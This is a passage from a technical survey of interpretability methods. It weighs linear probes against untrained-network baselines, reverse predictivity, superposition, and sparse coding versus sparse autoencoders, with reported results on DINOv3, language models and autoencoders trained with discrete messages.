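Many smooth functions have this form. A network contains only d of the features, with settings ω₁ to ω_d, but a linear probe can give feature i the weight β(ω_i)/d. Its prediction is then

ẑ(x) = (1/d) Σ β(ω_i) ψ_{ω_i}(x)

This is a sample average, so it approaches the full average as the sample grows. If no feature exceeds K in size and the average of β² is at most B², the expected squared error is at most K²B²/d. Doubling the number of features, d, halves this bound, even though nobody chose the features with z in mind.

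The result has two practical limits. B can be enormous for a property that depends on fine detail, so the probe may need more features than any real network has. The argument also shows only that good weights exist, not that a probe could find them from a few hundred videos.

A linear probe can fail to decode information that a network uses. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a nonlinear network as its last stage. The transformer was right about 95% of the time, but a linear probe on the activations entering the last stage was right only about 20% of the time. In some other runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe also succeeded. Saurez and colleagues argue that ordinary transformers have linearly readable features because their later parts read the activations through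 weighted sums. If so, a probe may succeed on a trained transformer because training favored linearly readable features, but only a comparison with an untrained network can show how much training contributed.

### Two pictures of a successful probe

Kutluozen and colleagues describe two kinds of representation that a linear probe can't tell apart. In a "linear world model", the probed properties account for most of the variation in the activations. In a "kernel machine", these properties are among many that can be read out from a rich set of features, and most of the variation is unrelated to them or depends on them nonlinearly.

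Suppose that k activations equal the k properties, each with a variance of 1, and that M further activations are uncorrelated with them and have a variance of s² each. A probe reads the properties perfectly whatever M and s are. But the properties' share of the total variance is

k / (k + s²M)

With two properties and 1,022 other activations, this share is 99.9% if s² is one millionth and 0.2% if s² is 1.

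**Reverse predictivity** measures this share by running the regression backwards, from the properties to the activations. Let z now be the list of all the properties and h the representation:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖h − (Wz + b)‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖²

Here W and b are the best-fitting weights and constants, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squares over all activations. The ordinary probe's score is then the forward R².

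The idea comes from neuroscience. *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) compared vision networks with neurons in a macaque brain area that helps recognise objects. The networks predicted about half the variance in the neurons' responses, but the neurons often failed to predict the networks' units. Predictions from one monkey's neurons to another's worked equally well in both directions. The units that the neurons could predict were better at predicting human behaviour, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026).

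A reverse R² of 0.2 is hard to interpret alone, because a few properties can't explain activations that vary in hundreds of independent ways. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore calculate a ceiling. The principal components of a representation are the directions along which it varies most, in descending order, with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on. If r of the properties are linearly independent, their predictions vary along at most r directions, and no r directions hold more variance than the first r components. It follows that

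R²_rev ≤ C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

Dividing R²_rev by C_r gives the share of the ceiling, which makes representations with different spreads of variance easier to compare.

**Spectral concentration** asks whether the leading components follow the properties, regardless of how much variance each component holds. If c_i is the i-th component and R²(c_i | z) is the share of its variance that a linear regression on the properties explains, then

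SC = (1/r) Σ R²(c_i | z), for i from 1 to r

For example, suppose there are two properties, the first component holds 90% of the variance and depends linearly on them, and the other components are unrelated to them. The reverse R² is 0.9, but the spectral concentration is only 0.5 because it weights the first two components equally.

**Transfer across conditions** tests a probe on images that look different but vary in the same properties. The researcher fits the weights w_A in condition A and applies them in condition B:

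ẑ = w_A · (h − h̄_B)

where h̄_B is the average representation in B. The score is the correlation between ẑ and the true values.

None of these measures tests whether a representation is addressable, meaning that each property has its own dimensions. They show how much of the representation the properties occupy. Rotating the axes doesn't change reverse predictivity or spectral concentration, so a representation whose two dimensions are elasticity plus friction and elasticity minus friction gets the maximum score on both.

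### A simulation with two properties

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the measures on a network whose inputs depended on two properties. They turned each pair of values into 256 random cosines, fed these to a two-layer network with 1,024 outputs, and compared an untrained version with two trained ones. Both trained versions were trained so that a linear readout could recover the two properties, and one also used strong weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights.

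| | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | about 1 | about 0.2 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.784 |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.994 |

The untrained network reached a forward R² of nearly 1 with only about 100 outputs. The ordinary probe therefore couldn't distinguish three representations in which the properties linearly explained anywhere from a fifth to almost all of the variance.

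Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that weight decay works by penalizing the large readout weights that weak encodings require. If an activation equals 0.1z, the readout needs a weight of 10 to recover z, and the squared penalty is 100. If the activation equals z, the weight and the penalty are both 1. However, the weight decay applied to every weight in the network, so it may also have shrunk the unrelated variation directly.

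The other 80% of the untrained network's variance consists of curved functions of the same two properties, since nothing else varied. When Kutluozen and colleagues plotted the activations in three dimensions, the grid of property values formed a saddle in the untrained network and a flat plane in the one with weight decay.

In the untrained network, spectral concentration rose with width, from 0.16 with four outputs to 0.71 with 1,024, but reverse R² stayed low. A high spectral concentration therefore does not prove that training has organised a representation around the properties.

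### DINOv3 on drawn scenes

To test pretrained networks, Kutluozen and colleagues made SVG-World, a set of computer-drawn scenes with four people and two animals. It has 10,000 images in each of two styles, AquaWorld and WestWorld. The animals are a dolphin and a turtle in AquaWorld and two horses in WestWorld, but the underlying layout is the same. The probes predict 12 coordinates that give the positions of the people and animals. The main backbone is DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, in a version that represents each image as 768 numbers.

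The forward R² was 0.88 for DINOv3 and 0.33 for an untrained copy. But much of this gap came from how the probe was fitted. The probes used ridge regression, which minimises

Σ (z − w·h − b)² + α‖w‖²

The penalty α discourages large weights. Untrained networks had 14 to 29 times less variance in their activations, so a probe needed larger weights to make the same predictions, and a fixed α penalised it more. When Kutluozen and colleagues chose α separately for each representation by cross-validation, the untrained score doubled to 0.66, while DINOv3's rose only to 0.91. An untrained baseline can therefore make a trained network look better than it is unless the researcher tunes the probe for both.

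Training helped most with small objects. With the fixed penalty, the average R² for the animals' positions was 0.87 with DINOv3 and 0.17 with the untrained network. A simpler set of drawings, each with a single smiley face, showed the same pattern. Probes on the untrained network recovered the face's position, size and skin colour well (R² above 0.85), but not the shape or position of the eyes and mouth (R² at most 0.23). Probes on random features recover properties that change many pixels much better than those that change only a few.

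The reverse R² was 0.18 for DINOv3 and 0.02 for the untrained network. In AquaWorld, the properties accounted for 35% of the attainable share in DINOv3 and 5% in the untrained network. Spectral concentration was 0.26 for DINOv3 and 0.03 for the untrained network. Pretraining thus made the positions a larger part of the representation, but DINOv3 was still far from a linear world model of them.

#### Other networks and raw pixels

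Kutluozen and colleagues repeated the tests with other networks, this time tuning the penalty and averaging over the two styles. Each cell below shows the pretrained score, then the untrained score.

| | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Cross-style correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3 base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
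| DINOv3 large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2 base | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.27 / 0.46 |
| Pixels (32 × 32) | 0.995 | 0.17 | 0.42 | not reported |

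In the DINOv3 family, probes decoded the positions slightly better from larger models, but the positions accounted for a smaller share of the variance. Larger models may represent more things besides position. On the collision videos, the large DINOv2 also produced fewer compositional codes than the small one. Such codes could be harder to find when the relevant properties account for less of the variance, but this is only a guess because the two studies used different models and images.

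The untrained scores rose with output width, as the theory of random features predicts. From small to large, the three versions of DINOv3 output 384, 768 and 1,024 numbers, and their untrained forward R² was 0.45, 0.66 and 0.74. The networks also differ in depth, so width may not be the only cause.

The last row of the table shows that a linear probe on images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels recovered the positions with an R² of 0.995, higher than for any of the networks. Position was therefore easy to read before any network had processed the image. By share of the ceiling, the pixels (0.42) also scored higher than DINOv3's summary vector (0.31), though lower than the average of the vectors that DINOv3 computes for separate patches (0.47). The gap between the trained and untrained networks shows what training adds to the architecture, not how much the trained network improves on the raw pixels.

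*Excess Separability* (2026) uses this second comparison in a test for whether a language model has seen exam questions in training. The test requires both a control with random labels and a comparison with the strongest classifier that uses only surface differences between the two sets of questions. For images, a probe on the pixels is a similar baseline.

#### Transfer between the two styles

With the averaged patch vectors and the fixed penalty, DINOv3's correlation fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles, and the untrained network's fell from 0.51 to 0.23. The gap between the two networks was almost the same within a style (0.41) as across styles (0.42). Kutluozen and colleagues consider this their strongest evidence that pretraining contributes something independent of style.

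The probe itself still depends on style, even though the gap is stable. With the best possible rescaling, predictions with a correlation of 0.65 would explain only about 42% of the variance. Without rescaling, the transferred predictions from DINOv3's summary vector were useless, with an R² of −58.8, because the two styles produce activations on different scales. After Kutluozen and colleagues rescaled them using half of the target images, R² was 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other.

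The advantage also doesn't hold for every network. Untrained CLIP transferred almost as well as pretrained CLIP, and untrained ResNet-50 transferred better than pretrained ResNet-50. The two styles use the same lanes for people and animals, so a pixel pattern that follows an object along its lane may work in both styles.

### Benchmarks with mixed results

On standard sets of simple images, the properties sometimes accounted for a much larger share of the untrained network's variance. The table shows DINOv3's results on three such benchmarks and on CelebA, a set of face photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes. It again lists the pretrained score first.

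| | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |
| CelebA | 0.39 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.07 | 0.28 / 0.07 |

On dSprites, pretraining more than doubled the forward R², while the reverse R² fell from 0.61 to 0.09. The three benchmarks show a single object against a plain background, so its position, size and colour account for much of the variation in pixel values. On 3D Shapes, the raw pixels already have a reverse R² of 0.84. An untrained network whose representation stays close to its input will also have a high reverse R², so neither a high reverse R² nor a high forward R² shows that a network has learned anything.

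On MPI3D, the untrained network has the higher reverse R², but the pretrained network has the higher reverse R² as a share of its ceiling. The untrained network's ceiling is 0.96 because its variance lies in very few directions, while the pretrained network's ceiling is 0.35.

How the properties are encoded can also change whether a trained network scores above or below an untrained one. When Kutluozen and colleagues represented each cyclic property, such as hue, by its sine and cosine, DINOv3's reverse R² on 3D Shapes was 0.56 below the untrained network's. When they instead numbered all the values in order, it was 0.08 above. The sign of the difference changed with the encoding for two of the six combinations of network and benchmark.

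Reverse R² can depend on how the researcher encodes a factor, even when the representation stays the same. Suppose a representation has two activations, cos θ and sin θ, where θ is an angle that takes all values equally often. If the researcher encodes the angle as its sine and cosine, the reverse R² is 1. If the researcher instead encodes it as a single number θ from −π to π, the reverse R² is about 0.30. This is because θ is uncorrelated with cos θ, and its covariance with sin θ is 1 and its variance is π²/3, so it explains 3/π² of the total variance.

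### What a low score leaves open

A low reverse R² rules out a linear world model of the chosen properties, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of structure. Kutluozen and colleagues say their measures can miss curved, sparse and low-variance encodings.

Curved encodings occur in real networks. Lee and colleagues list studies that found that language models represent days of the week on a circle and numbers on a spiral. A network can encode such a property precisely and still score poorly if the researcher describes the property with a single number.

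A sparse feature is active for only a few inputs, so it can add little to a representation's total variance, however important it is when it occurs. An activation that is 1 for 1% of images and 0 for the rest has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, about 1/25 of the variance of one that is 1 for half of them (0.25). Later layers can also give large weights to a direction with little variance, so a property's share of the variance doesn't show how much the network uses it.

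Another, simpler explanation for low scores is that a general-purpose network has to represent many other properties, which may leave only a small share of the representation for the 12 positions. Reverse predictivity can't distinguish a network that encodes many other properties linearly from one with tangled, curved features. The forward probe, in turn, can fail on linearly encoded properties when many of them share a few directions.

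### The older dispute about powerful probes

Random features are a problem even for the simplest probe. An older debate was about whether a probe learns a task from its training labels instead of revealing what the representation had already organised.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their real task was to name the part of speech of each word in a sentence from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 and kept it wherever the word appeared. Since the labels are arbitrary, a probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with which word. They define

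selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer barely improved accuracy on the real task but made the probe far better at memorising, so its high score is weaker evidence about the representation.

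A control task tests how well a probe can memorise by fitting it to random labels on the same representation. An untrained baseline tests what training contributed, by fitting the probe to the original labels on an untrained network's representation. SynFlowNet's probes could pass a random-label control without showing that training contributed anything, because the true properties are just as easy to read from the untrained copy.

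#### The case for stronger probes

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* rejects the choice between learning a task and revealing information. If probing means estimating mutual information, a better probe is simply a better instrument. Let H_q(y | h) be the cross-entropy of a probe q on new data. It can't be lower than the true remaining uncertainty H(y | h), so

I(h; y) ≥ H(y) − H_q(y | h)

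A property with five equally likely levels has an entropy H(y) of 2.32 bits. If a linear probe predicts it with a cross-entropy of 1 bit, the representation contains at least 1.32 bits of information about it. If a nonlinear probe reaches 0.5 bits, the representation contains at least 1.82 bits. The linear probe missed half a bit that the nonlinear probe found, so being weaker did not make it more faithful to the representation.

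Pimentel and colleagues also object to penalising memorisation, since knowing a language involves memorising words. They compare a representation with a version stripped of context instead of using random labels. In their experiments on 11 languages, BERT's activations gave a higher estimate of information about parts of speech than vectors for isolated words did in only five. They concede that a simple probe may show how easily later users of the representation could extract information, and that their measure does not capture this.

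The dispute is therefore partly about whether a probe should test if information is present or how easily it can be extracted. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) later added ease of extraction to the theory by measuring how much a reader can learn from limited data. Like usable information, this quantity can increase when a network processes its input.

#### Limits of control tasks

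Selectivity depends on the representation as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang found that the same linear probe was more selective on ELMo's second layer than on its first, which they attribute to word identity being harder to read from the second layer. So accuracy on a control task also reflects the representation.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) shows how Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measure can mislead. Its method scored 74.48% on a control task with random part-of-speech labels, only about 20 points below its score on the real task. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't help a probe predict random labels.

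A useful control has to account for the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examines probes that predict whether inserting a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning will lead the model to the right answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position alone. One control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers outperform this control, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for one language model and 0.263 for the other.

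A probe on the ramp videos could take a comparable shortcut by memorising a level for each of the 25 combinations. Testing on held-out combinations guards against this, but a comparison with an untrained backbone is still needed, because its random features could also carry real information about new combinations.

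## Concepts that are linearly encoded but that a linear probe cannot recover

Random features can make a linear probe succeed too easily. A probe can also fail on a concept that the network encodes linearly, by adding a fixed vector to the representation whenever the concept is present. This can happen under superposition, when a representation encodes more concepts than it has dimensions.

Let z_i be the strength of concept i in an input, or 0 if the concept is absent, and let a_i be the vector it adds. The representation is then

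h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish linear encoding, which the formula above expresses, from linear accessibility, which researchers often treat as the same claim. Linear accessibility means that each concept also has a probe vector b_i for which b_i · h is close to z_i. If no a_i is a weighted sum of the others, linear encoding guarantees linear accessibility. With more concepts than dimensions, some a_i must be weighted sums of others, so the guarantee no longer holds.

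### Three concepts in two dimensions

Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, analyse a small case with three concepts and two activations. At most two concepts are active at once, with strengths between 0 and 1. Suppose their vectors point 120 degrees apart:

a₁ = (2, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

A probe must tell whether z₁ is above ½. The training data pair concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never concept 1 with concept 3. The weights w = (0.5, 0.29) give

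w · h = z₁ − 0.5z₃

This probe classifies the training data perfectly. In that data, concept 3 is always absent when concept 1 is present, so the result is exactly z₁. When concept 1 is absent, the result is never above 0. But if z₁ = 0.7 and z₃ = 0.6, a pairing that is not in the training data, the result is 0.4 and the probe wrongly classifies concept 1 as absent. If the strengths are spread evenly, the probe is right on 75% of such pairs, and all its errors are missed cases of concept 1.

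Adding the missing pairs to the training data would not solve the problem. The boundary z₁ = ½ is a flat plane in concept space, but in activation space it has a corner at (1, 0), from which it runs parallel to a₂ when concept 2 is present and parallel to a₃ when concept 3 is present. A linear probe's boundary is straight, so it can't match this corner. For example, strengths of (0.6, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0, 1) give the activations (0.7, 0.87) and (0.7, −0.87), and the probe should answer "yes" to both. The point halfway between them, (0.7, 0), comes from concept 1 alone at a strength of 0.35, so the probe should answer "no" there. A weighted sum at the halfway point is the average of its values at the two ends, so any linear probe that gets both ends right gets the middle wrong.

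The activations still determine z₁. A second set of weights, w′ = (0.5, −0.29), gives z₁ − 0.5z₂, and for every permitted combination

z₁ = max(0, w · h, w′ · h)

A readout needs only one nonlinear step to recover the concept exactly.

### Counting dimensions

With many concepts, the output of the probe for concept i is the sum of z_j(b_i · a_j) over all active concepts j. The term for concept i is the signal and the others are interference. Two random unit vectors in d dimensions typically have a dot product of magnitude about 1/√d. If k other concepts are active and their terms all have the same sign, the interference is about k/√d, so d must grow with k² to keep it small.

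Garg and colleagues prove that this is close to the best possible. Linear recovery of every combination of k concepts out of m requires a number of dimensions on the order of (k²/ln k) ln(m/k). Nonlinear recovery requires only about k ln(m/k), a classical result from compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements. For a million concepts with 100 active, Barin Pacela and colleagues calculate

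nonlinear: 100 × ln 10,000 ≈ 920 dimensions

linear: (100² / ln 100) × ln 10,000 = 20,000 dimensions

They note that a typical language model's 4,096 dimensions lie between the two. But both figures leave out constant factors, so they show how the requirements grow, not where a real model would fail. Elsewhere the same paper uses a factor of 2 for nonlinear recovery, which would raise 920 to 1,840. Adding a constant and one activation function, such as one that sets negative outputs to 0, doesn't avoid the linear bound.

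The linear bound also covers the worst possible inputs. When overlaps are random, some raise the probe's output and others lower it, so the interference is typically about √k/√d. With 100 equally strong concepts in 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.16 times the signal, compared with 1.56 times if all the overlaps have the same sign. A linear probe could therefore work on most inputs and fail on those where most of the overlaps have the same sign.

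Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built artificial activations with 16,384 known concepts in 768 dimensions, of which about 34 concepts are active at a time. The linear formula, without its constant, gives about 2,000 dimensions for this case, but linear probes detected the concepts in 768 with an AUC of 0.9999 and an F1 score of 0.974 (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms). So superposition alone does not prevent a probe from working on familiar kinds of input.

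Whether a probe seems to recover a concept also depends on the score. If m concepts are uncorrelated, the R² values of their best linear probes add up to at most d, because a d-dimensional representation can vary in only d independent directions. The average R² is then at most d/m, or 0.047 for 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions. A rare concept can stand out clearly whenever it occurs and still have a tiny R², because most of the error comes from slight interference on the many inputs without it.

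### Sparse coding and sparse autoencoders

Sparse coding looks for a short list of concepts that explains a given representation. In the example with three concepts, the activations (1.1, −0.52) could come from strengths of (0.7, 0, 0.6) or (0.8, 0.2, 0.8), among others, but only the first has at most two active concepts and no negative strengths. Let A be the dictionary, the table whose columns are the vectors a_i. Sparse coding finds the list of strengths c that minimises

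½‖h − Ac‖² + λ Σ|c_i|

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises large total strength, which drives most entries to 0. An algorithm called FISTA solves this in repeated small steps:

1. Start with all strengths at 0.
2. Compute the part of h that Ac doesn't yet explain.
3. Raise the strengths of concepts whose vectors point along this remainder, and lower those of concepts that point against it.
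4. Move every strength towards 0 by a fixed amount, and set any that would cross 0 to exactly 0.
5. Return to step 2, using the previous change as momentum, until the strengths settle.

If the dictionary is unknown, dictionary learning alternates between finding strengths with the current dictionary and adjusting the dictionary to improve the reconstructions. Barin Pacela and colleagues call their version DL-FISTA.

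A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, replaces the search with a trained encoder. It computes

c = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec c + b_dec

where σ keeps most entries of c at 0, for example by keeping only the k largest. Training adjusts all the weights so that ĥ is close to h, and the columns of W_dec become the learned dictionary. A new input then requires a single pass instead of a hundred or more steps. This is called amortised inference, because training pays the cost of the search in advance.

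However, the encoder adapts to the combinations in its training data. In the example with three concepts, the weights w recover z₁ perfectly from the training pairs, so training doesn't push the encoder to account for concept 3 when concept 1 is present. A standard encoder also computes only one weighted sum per entry of c, so it can't take the maximum of two. Sparse coding can handle the new pair because its dictionary already contains a₃, learned from the pairs of concepts 2 and 3.

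### New combinations of synthetic concepts

Barin Pacela and colleagues tested this at larger scales with random dictionaries. The task was again to tell whether concept 1 had a strength above ½. In training, concept 1 occurred only with concepts from the first half of the list, and in the test only with concepts from the second half. FISTA with the true dictionary was right about 97% of the time at every scale up to 10,000 concepts, so the task was solvable, although no researcher knows the true dictionary of a real network.

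With a learned dictionary, the results depended on the number of concepts. With up to 500 concepts, DL-FISTA reached about 92% on the new combinations and a linear probe 83%. In a separate experiment with 100 concepts, ten of them active, and 47 dimensions, DL-FISTA reached 88% and the linear probe 68% once there were at least 1,000 training examples, and all the SAEs did worse than the probe. With several thousand concepts, DL-FISTA failed to find a good dictionary and did worse than the probe.

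#### The encoder or the dictionary?

The conference abstract of *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, published in August 2026 at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, attributes the SAEs' failure to the encoder. It reports that solving for each input separately substantially improves results on new combinations, even with an SAE's dictionary. But in the revised version, Barin Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is the main problem.

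Their evidence comes from keeping each SAE's dictionary and replacing its encoder with FISTA. They matched each learned concept to its closest true one, then measured the average correlation between recovered and true strengths. For most SAEs, the correlation stayed at roughly 0.15–0.4 whether the original encoder or FISTA found the strengths, while DL-FISTA with its own dictionary reached 0.75–0.95. The SAEs' dictionary vectors had the right lengths but the wrong directions. The exception was at small scales, where SAEs that keep the k largest entries learned vectors close to the true ones.

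The revised diagnosis fits these results better, but the encoder also contributes to the failure. With 5,000 concepts and a well-chosen penalty, replacing the encoder raised the correlation from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs. In the example with three concepts, an SAE with a larger encoder recovered the training combinations almost perfectly but assigned every new pair to one of those combinations.

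*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) suggests why varied combinations matter for the dictionary as well. It proves that if the data include every combination of concepts, any rival dictionary that is efficient in both size and description length must use at least twice as many concepts for some inputs. Experiments that withhold combinations don't meet that condition.

### Language models

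The true concepts in real networks are unknown, so Barin Pacela and colleagues compared how well logistic probes classified text when given different inputs. The eight tasks included identifying professions in biographies and sentiment in reviews. The Gemma figures follow the paper's corrigendum, which corrects their presentation but doesn't change the conclusions.

| Input to the probe | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
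|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| SAE codes | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| DL-FISTA codes | 92.38% | 95.79% |

On Gemma, DL-FISTA beat the SAE on all eight tasks and raw activations on six, but it beat raw activations by only 0.17 points on average. The test texts also came from the same sources as the training texts. No public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text, so nobody has yet shown that the failure on new combinations occurs in a real language model.

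Linear probes have a strong practical record against SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. Their SAE probes used up to 128 entries of the code, the ones that differed most between the two classes. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, as a practitioner might, first from five standard methods and then from those five plus SAE probes. SAE probes were chosen on 14 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered average test performance. They also didn't help when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced, and they did no better than ordinary logistic regression when some labels were wrong.

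Ordinary probes also generally did better on eight datasets whose test texts differed from the training texts. In one task, a single SAE entry detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the text was translated into French, because it responded to the English words. Translation is a different kind of shift from a new combination of known concepts, but in both cases performance depends on what the dictionary learned.

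Stronger baselines explain part of the disagreement with earlier results that were more favourable to SAE probes. When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE probes use all the words in a text but ordinary probes use only the last word, the SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets. This fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also combine words. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that positive and negative studies also differ in their features and classifiers, so their results need not conflict.

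Newer SAEs have narrowed the gap. *Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) reports a design that beats raw activations on SAEBench when the probe can use only a few features. The gains were marginal on the datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues.

SAEs' poor record means that superposition is no reason to replace a linear probe with an SAE by default. Even in the artificial data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, where every concept is linearly encoded, the best SAE had an F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for linear probes. SAEs' poor record doesn't prove that linear access is enough, though, because a bad dictionary can lose information that the raw activations contain.

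### What a failed linear probe shows

A failed probe shows that no weighted sum it could learn from the available examples predicts the chosen label well. Whether superposition is a plausible cause depends on how badly the probe fails. If the concepts are uncorrelated, the covariance between the representation and concept i is

Cov(h, z_i) = Var(z_i) a_i

This isn't zero, so with enough data a linear probe must do at least slightly better than always guessing the average. Superposition therefore weakens the probe's signal but doesn't remove it. If a probe does no better than guessing the average despite plenty of data, as with code B, that suggests the concept is absent, nonlinearly encoded or masked by correlated concepts.

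A linear probe may also fail because of the label it is trained to predict. Lee and colleagues describe probes on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. The probes identified black and white pieces with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. Colour depends on both ownership and whose turn it is, so a network can encode ownership linearly while a linear probe for colour fails. Someone who probed only for colour could have concluded that the network had no linear representation of the board.

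#### Could short messages reveal such concepts?

None of these studies includes a communication game, so we can only reason about whether a communication test could succeed where a linear probe fails. It could in the example with three concepts, because a sender with a hidden layer could compute the maximum of the two weighted sums and use one symbol to report whether z₁ is above ½. A nonlinear probe with the same hidden layer could also succeed, so the advantage would come from the extra computation rather than the narrow channel.

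The game would also have to reward information about concept 1, because a short message could not list all the active concepts in superposition. Specifying which 100 of a million concepts are active takes about 1,470 bits, while a two-symbol ramp message carries only 4.6.

New combinations of concepts would probably still be difficult. The sender's encoder, like an SAE's, is trained on a limited set of combinations. If that set had no pairs of concepts 1 and 3, the faulty weights w would score as well in the game as the correct formula. Kaszyński's collision game can't settle this, because a linear probe could already recover the properties there. A direct test would give the sender artificial activations with known concepts in superposition, withhold some pairs from training, and compare the sender's messages with a linear probe, a nonlinear probe and sparse coding.

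## Reading combinations never seen in training

Linear probes often do worse on new combinations of familiar values, as the experiments with random dictionaries showed. Two groups have used such combinations to test whether learned representations have a structure that linear readouts can recombine. One compared autoencoders with discrete internal messages to autoencoders with continuous codes. The other worked out what structure a representation must have for the readouts to succeed.

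### Autoencoders with a message in the middle

In *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022) trained autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. (This is a different Xu from the one who defined usable information.) This early study used small networks trained from scratch on simple images, so it doesn't cover large pretrained backbones.

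In one design, the bottleneck was a message of about ten symbols. One network wrote the symbols one at a time, each depending on those before it. A second network read them in order and turned them into a single vector, and further layers redrew the image from that vector. This setup is called a reconstruction game, and it was trained with the straight-through Gumbel-Softmax method. Xu and colleagues note that "speaker" and "listener" are other names for the encoder and decoder here.

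In the other design, the bottleneck was ten continuous numbers, each of which should ideally vary with one property of the image. The β-VAE method encourages this by penalising the amount of information they contain, with β setting the strength of the penalty. A variant, β-TCVAE, penalises statistical dependence between the numbers. A β-VAE with β = 0 has no penalty and is close to an ordinary autoencoder.

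One set of images was dSprites, simple shapes that vary in outline, size, rotation and two position coordinates. The other was MPI3D, photographs of an object held by a robot arm. Each combination of values has exactly one image. The test had four steps:

1. Pick 10% of the images at random for training, so that every other image shows a new combination.
2. Train the autoencoder on these images without labels.
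3. Freeze it and fit a linear readout for each property, typically with 500 labelled training images.
4. Score the readouts on the images left out.

The readouts could take their input from the layer before the bottleneck, the bottleneck itself or the layer after it. The table gives accuracy for classification tasks and R² for regression tasks, both on new dSprites combinations.

| Input to the linear readout | Message network | β-VAE with β = 0 |
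|---|---|---|
| Layer before the bottleneck | 90.6%, R² 0.85 | 84.3%, R² 0.84 |
| Bottleneck | 38.8%, R² 0.10 | 71.0%, R² 0.63 |
| Layer after the bottleneck | 99.9%, R² 0.98 | 97.9%, R² 0.74 |

The linear readout did badly on the message but almost perfectly on the layer that decodes it. That layer receives only the message, so decoding increased the usable information without adding any mutual information.

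#### Why the message was hard to read

The linear readout couldn't fit even the 500 labelled images, scoring 46% and an R² of 0.13. Xu and colleagues had expected it to perform poorly because they did not think sequences of discrete symbols would be linearly separable. One reason is that a symbol's meaning can depend on the symbols before it.

The input format may also have contributed to the poor fit. In one-hot form, ten symbols from a vocabulary of 256 give 2,560 inputs. A linear readout with that many weights can usually fit 500 images closely, even if the messages are meaningless. The poor fit therefore suggests that the readout received each symbol as a single number, a format that would treat symbol 200 as twice symbol 100.

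Decision-tree readouts can split such numbers at any point, and they fitted the labelled images well (97% and 0.84). But on new combinations they scored only 55% and 0.57 from the message, compared with 99.5% and 0.96 from the layer after it. So the message was hard to learn to read from 500 labels, even with a more flexible readout.

A low probe score on a message doesn't show that training with the bottleneck produced a poor representation, since a probe may score well on the layers before and after the message.

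#### Did the message improve the representation?

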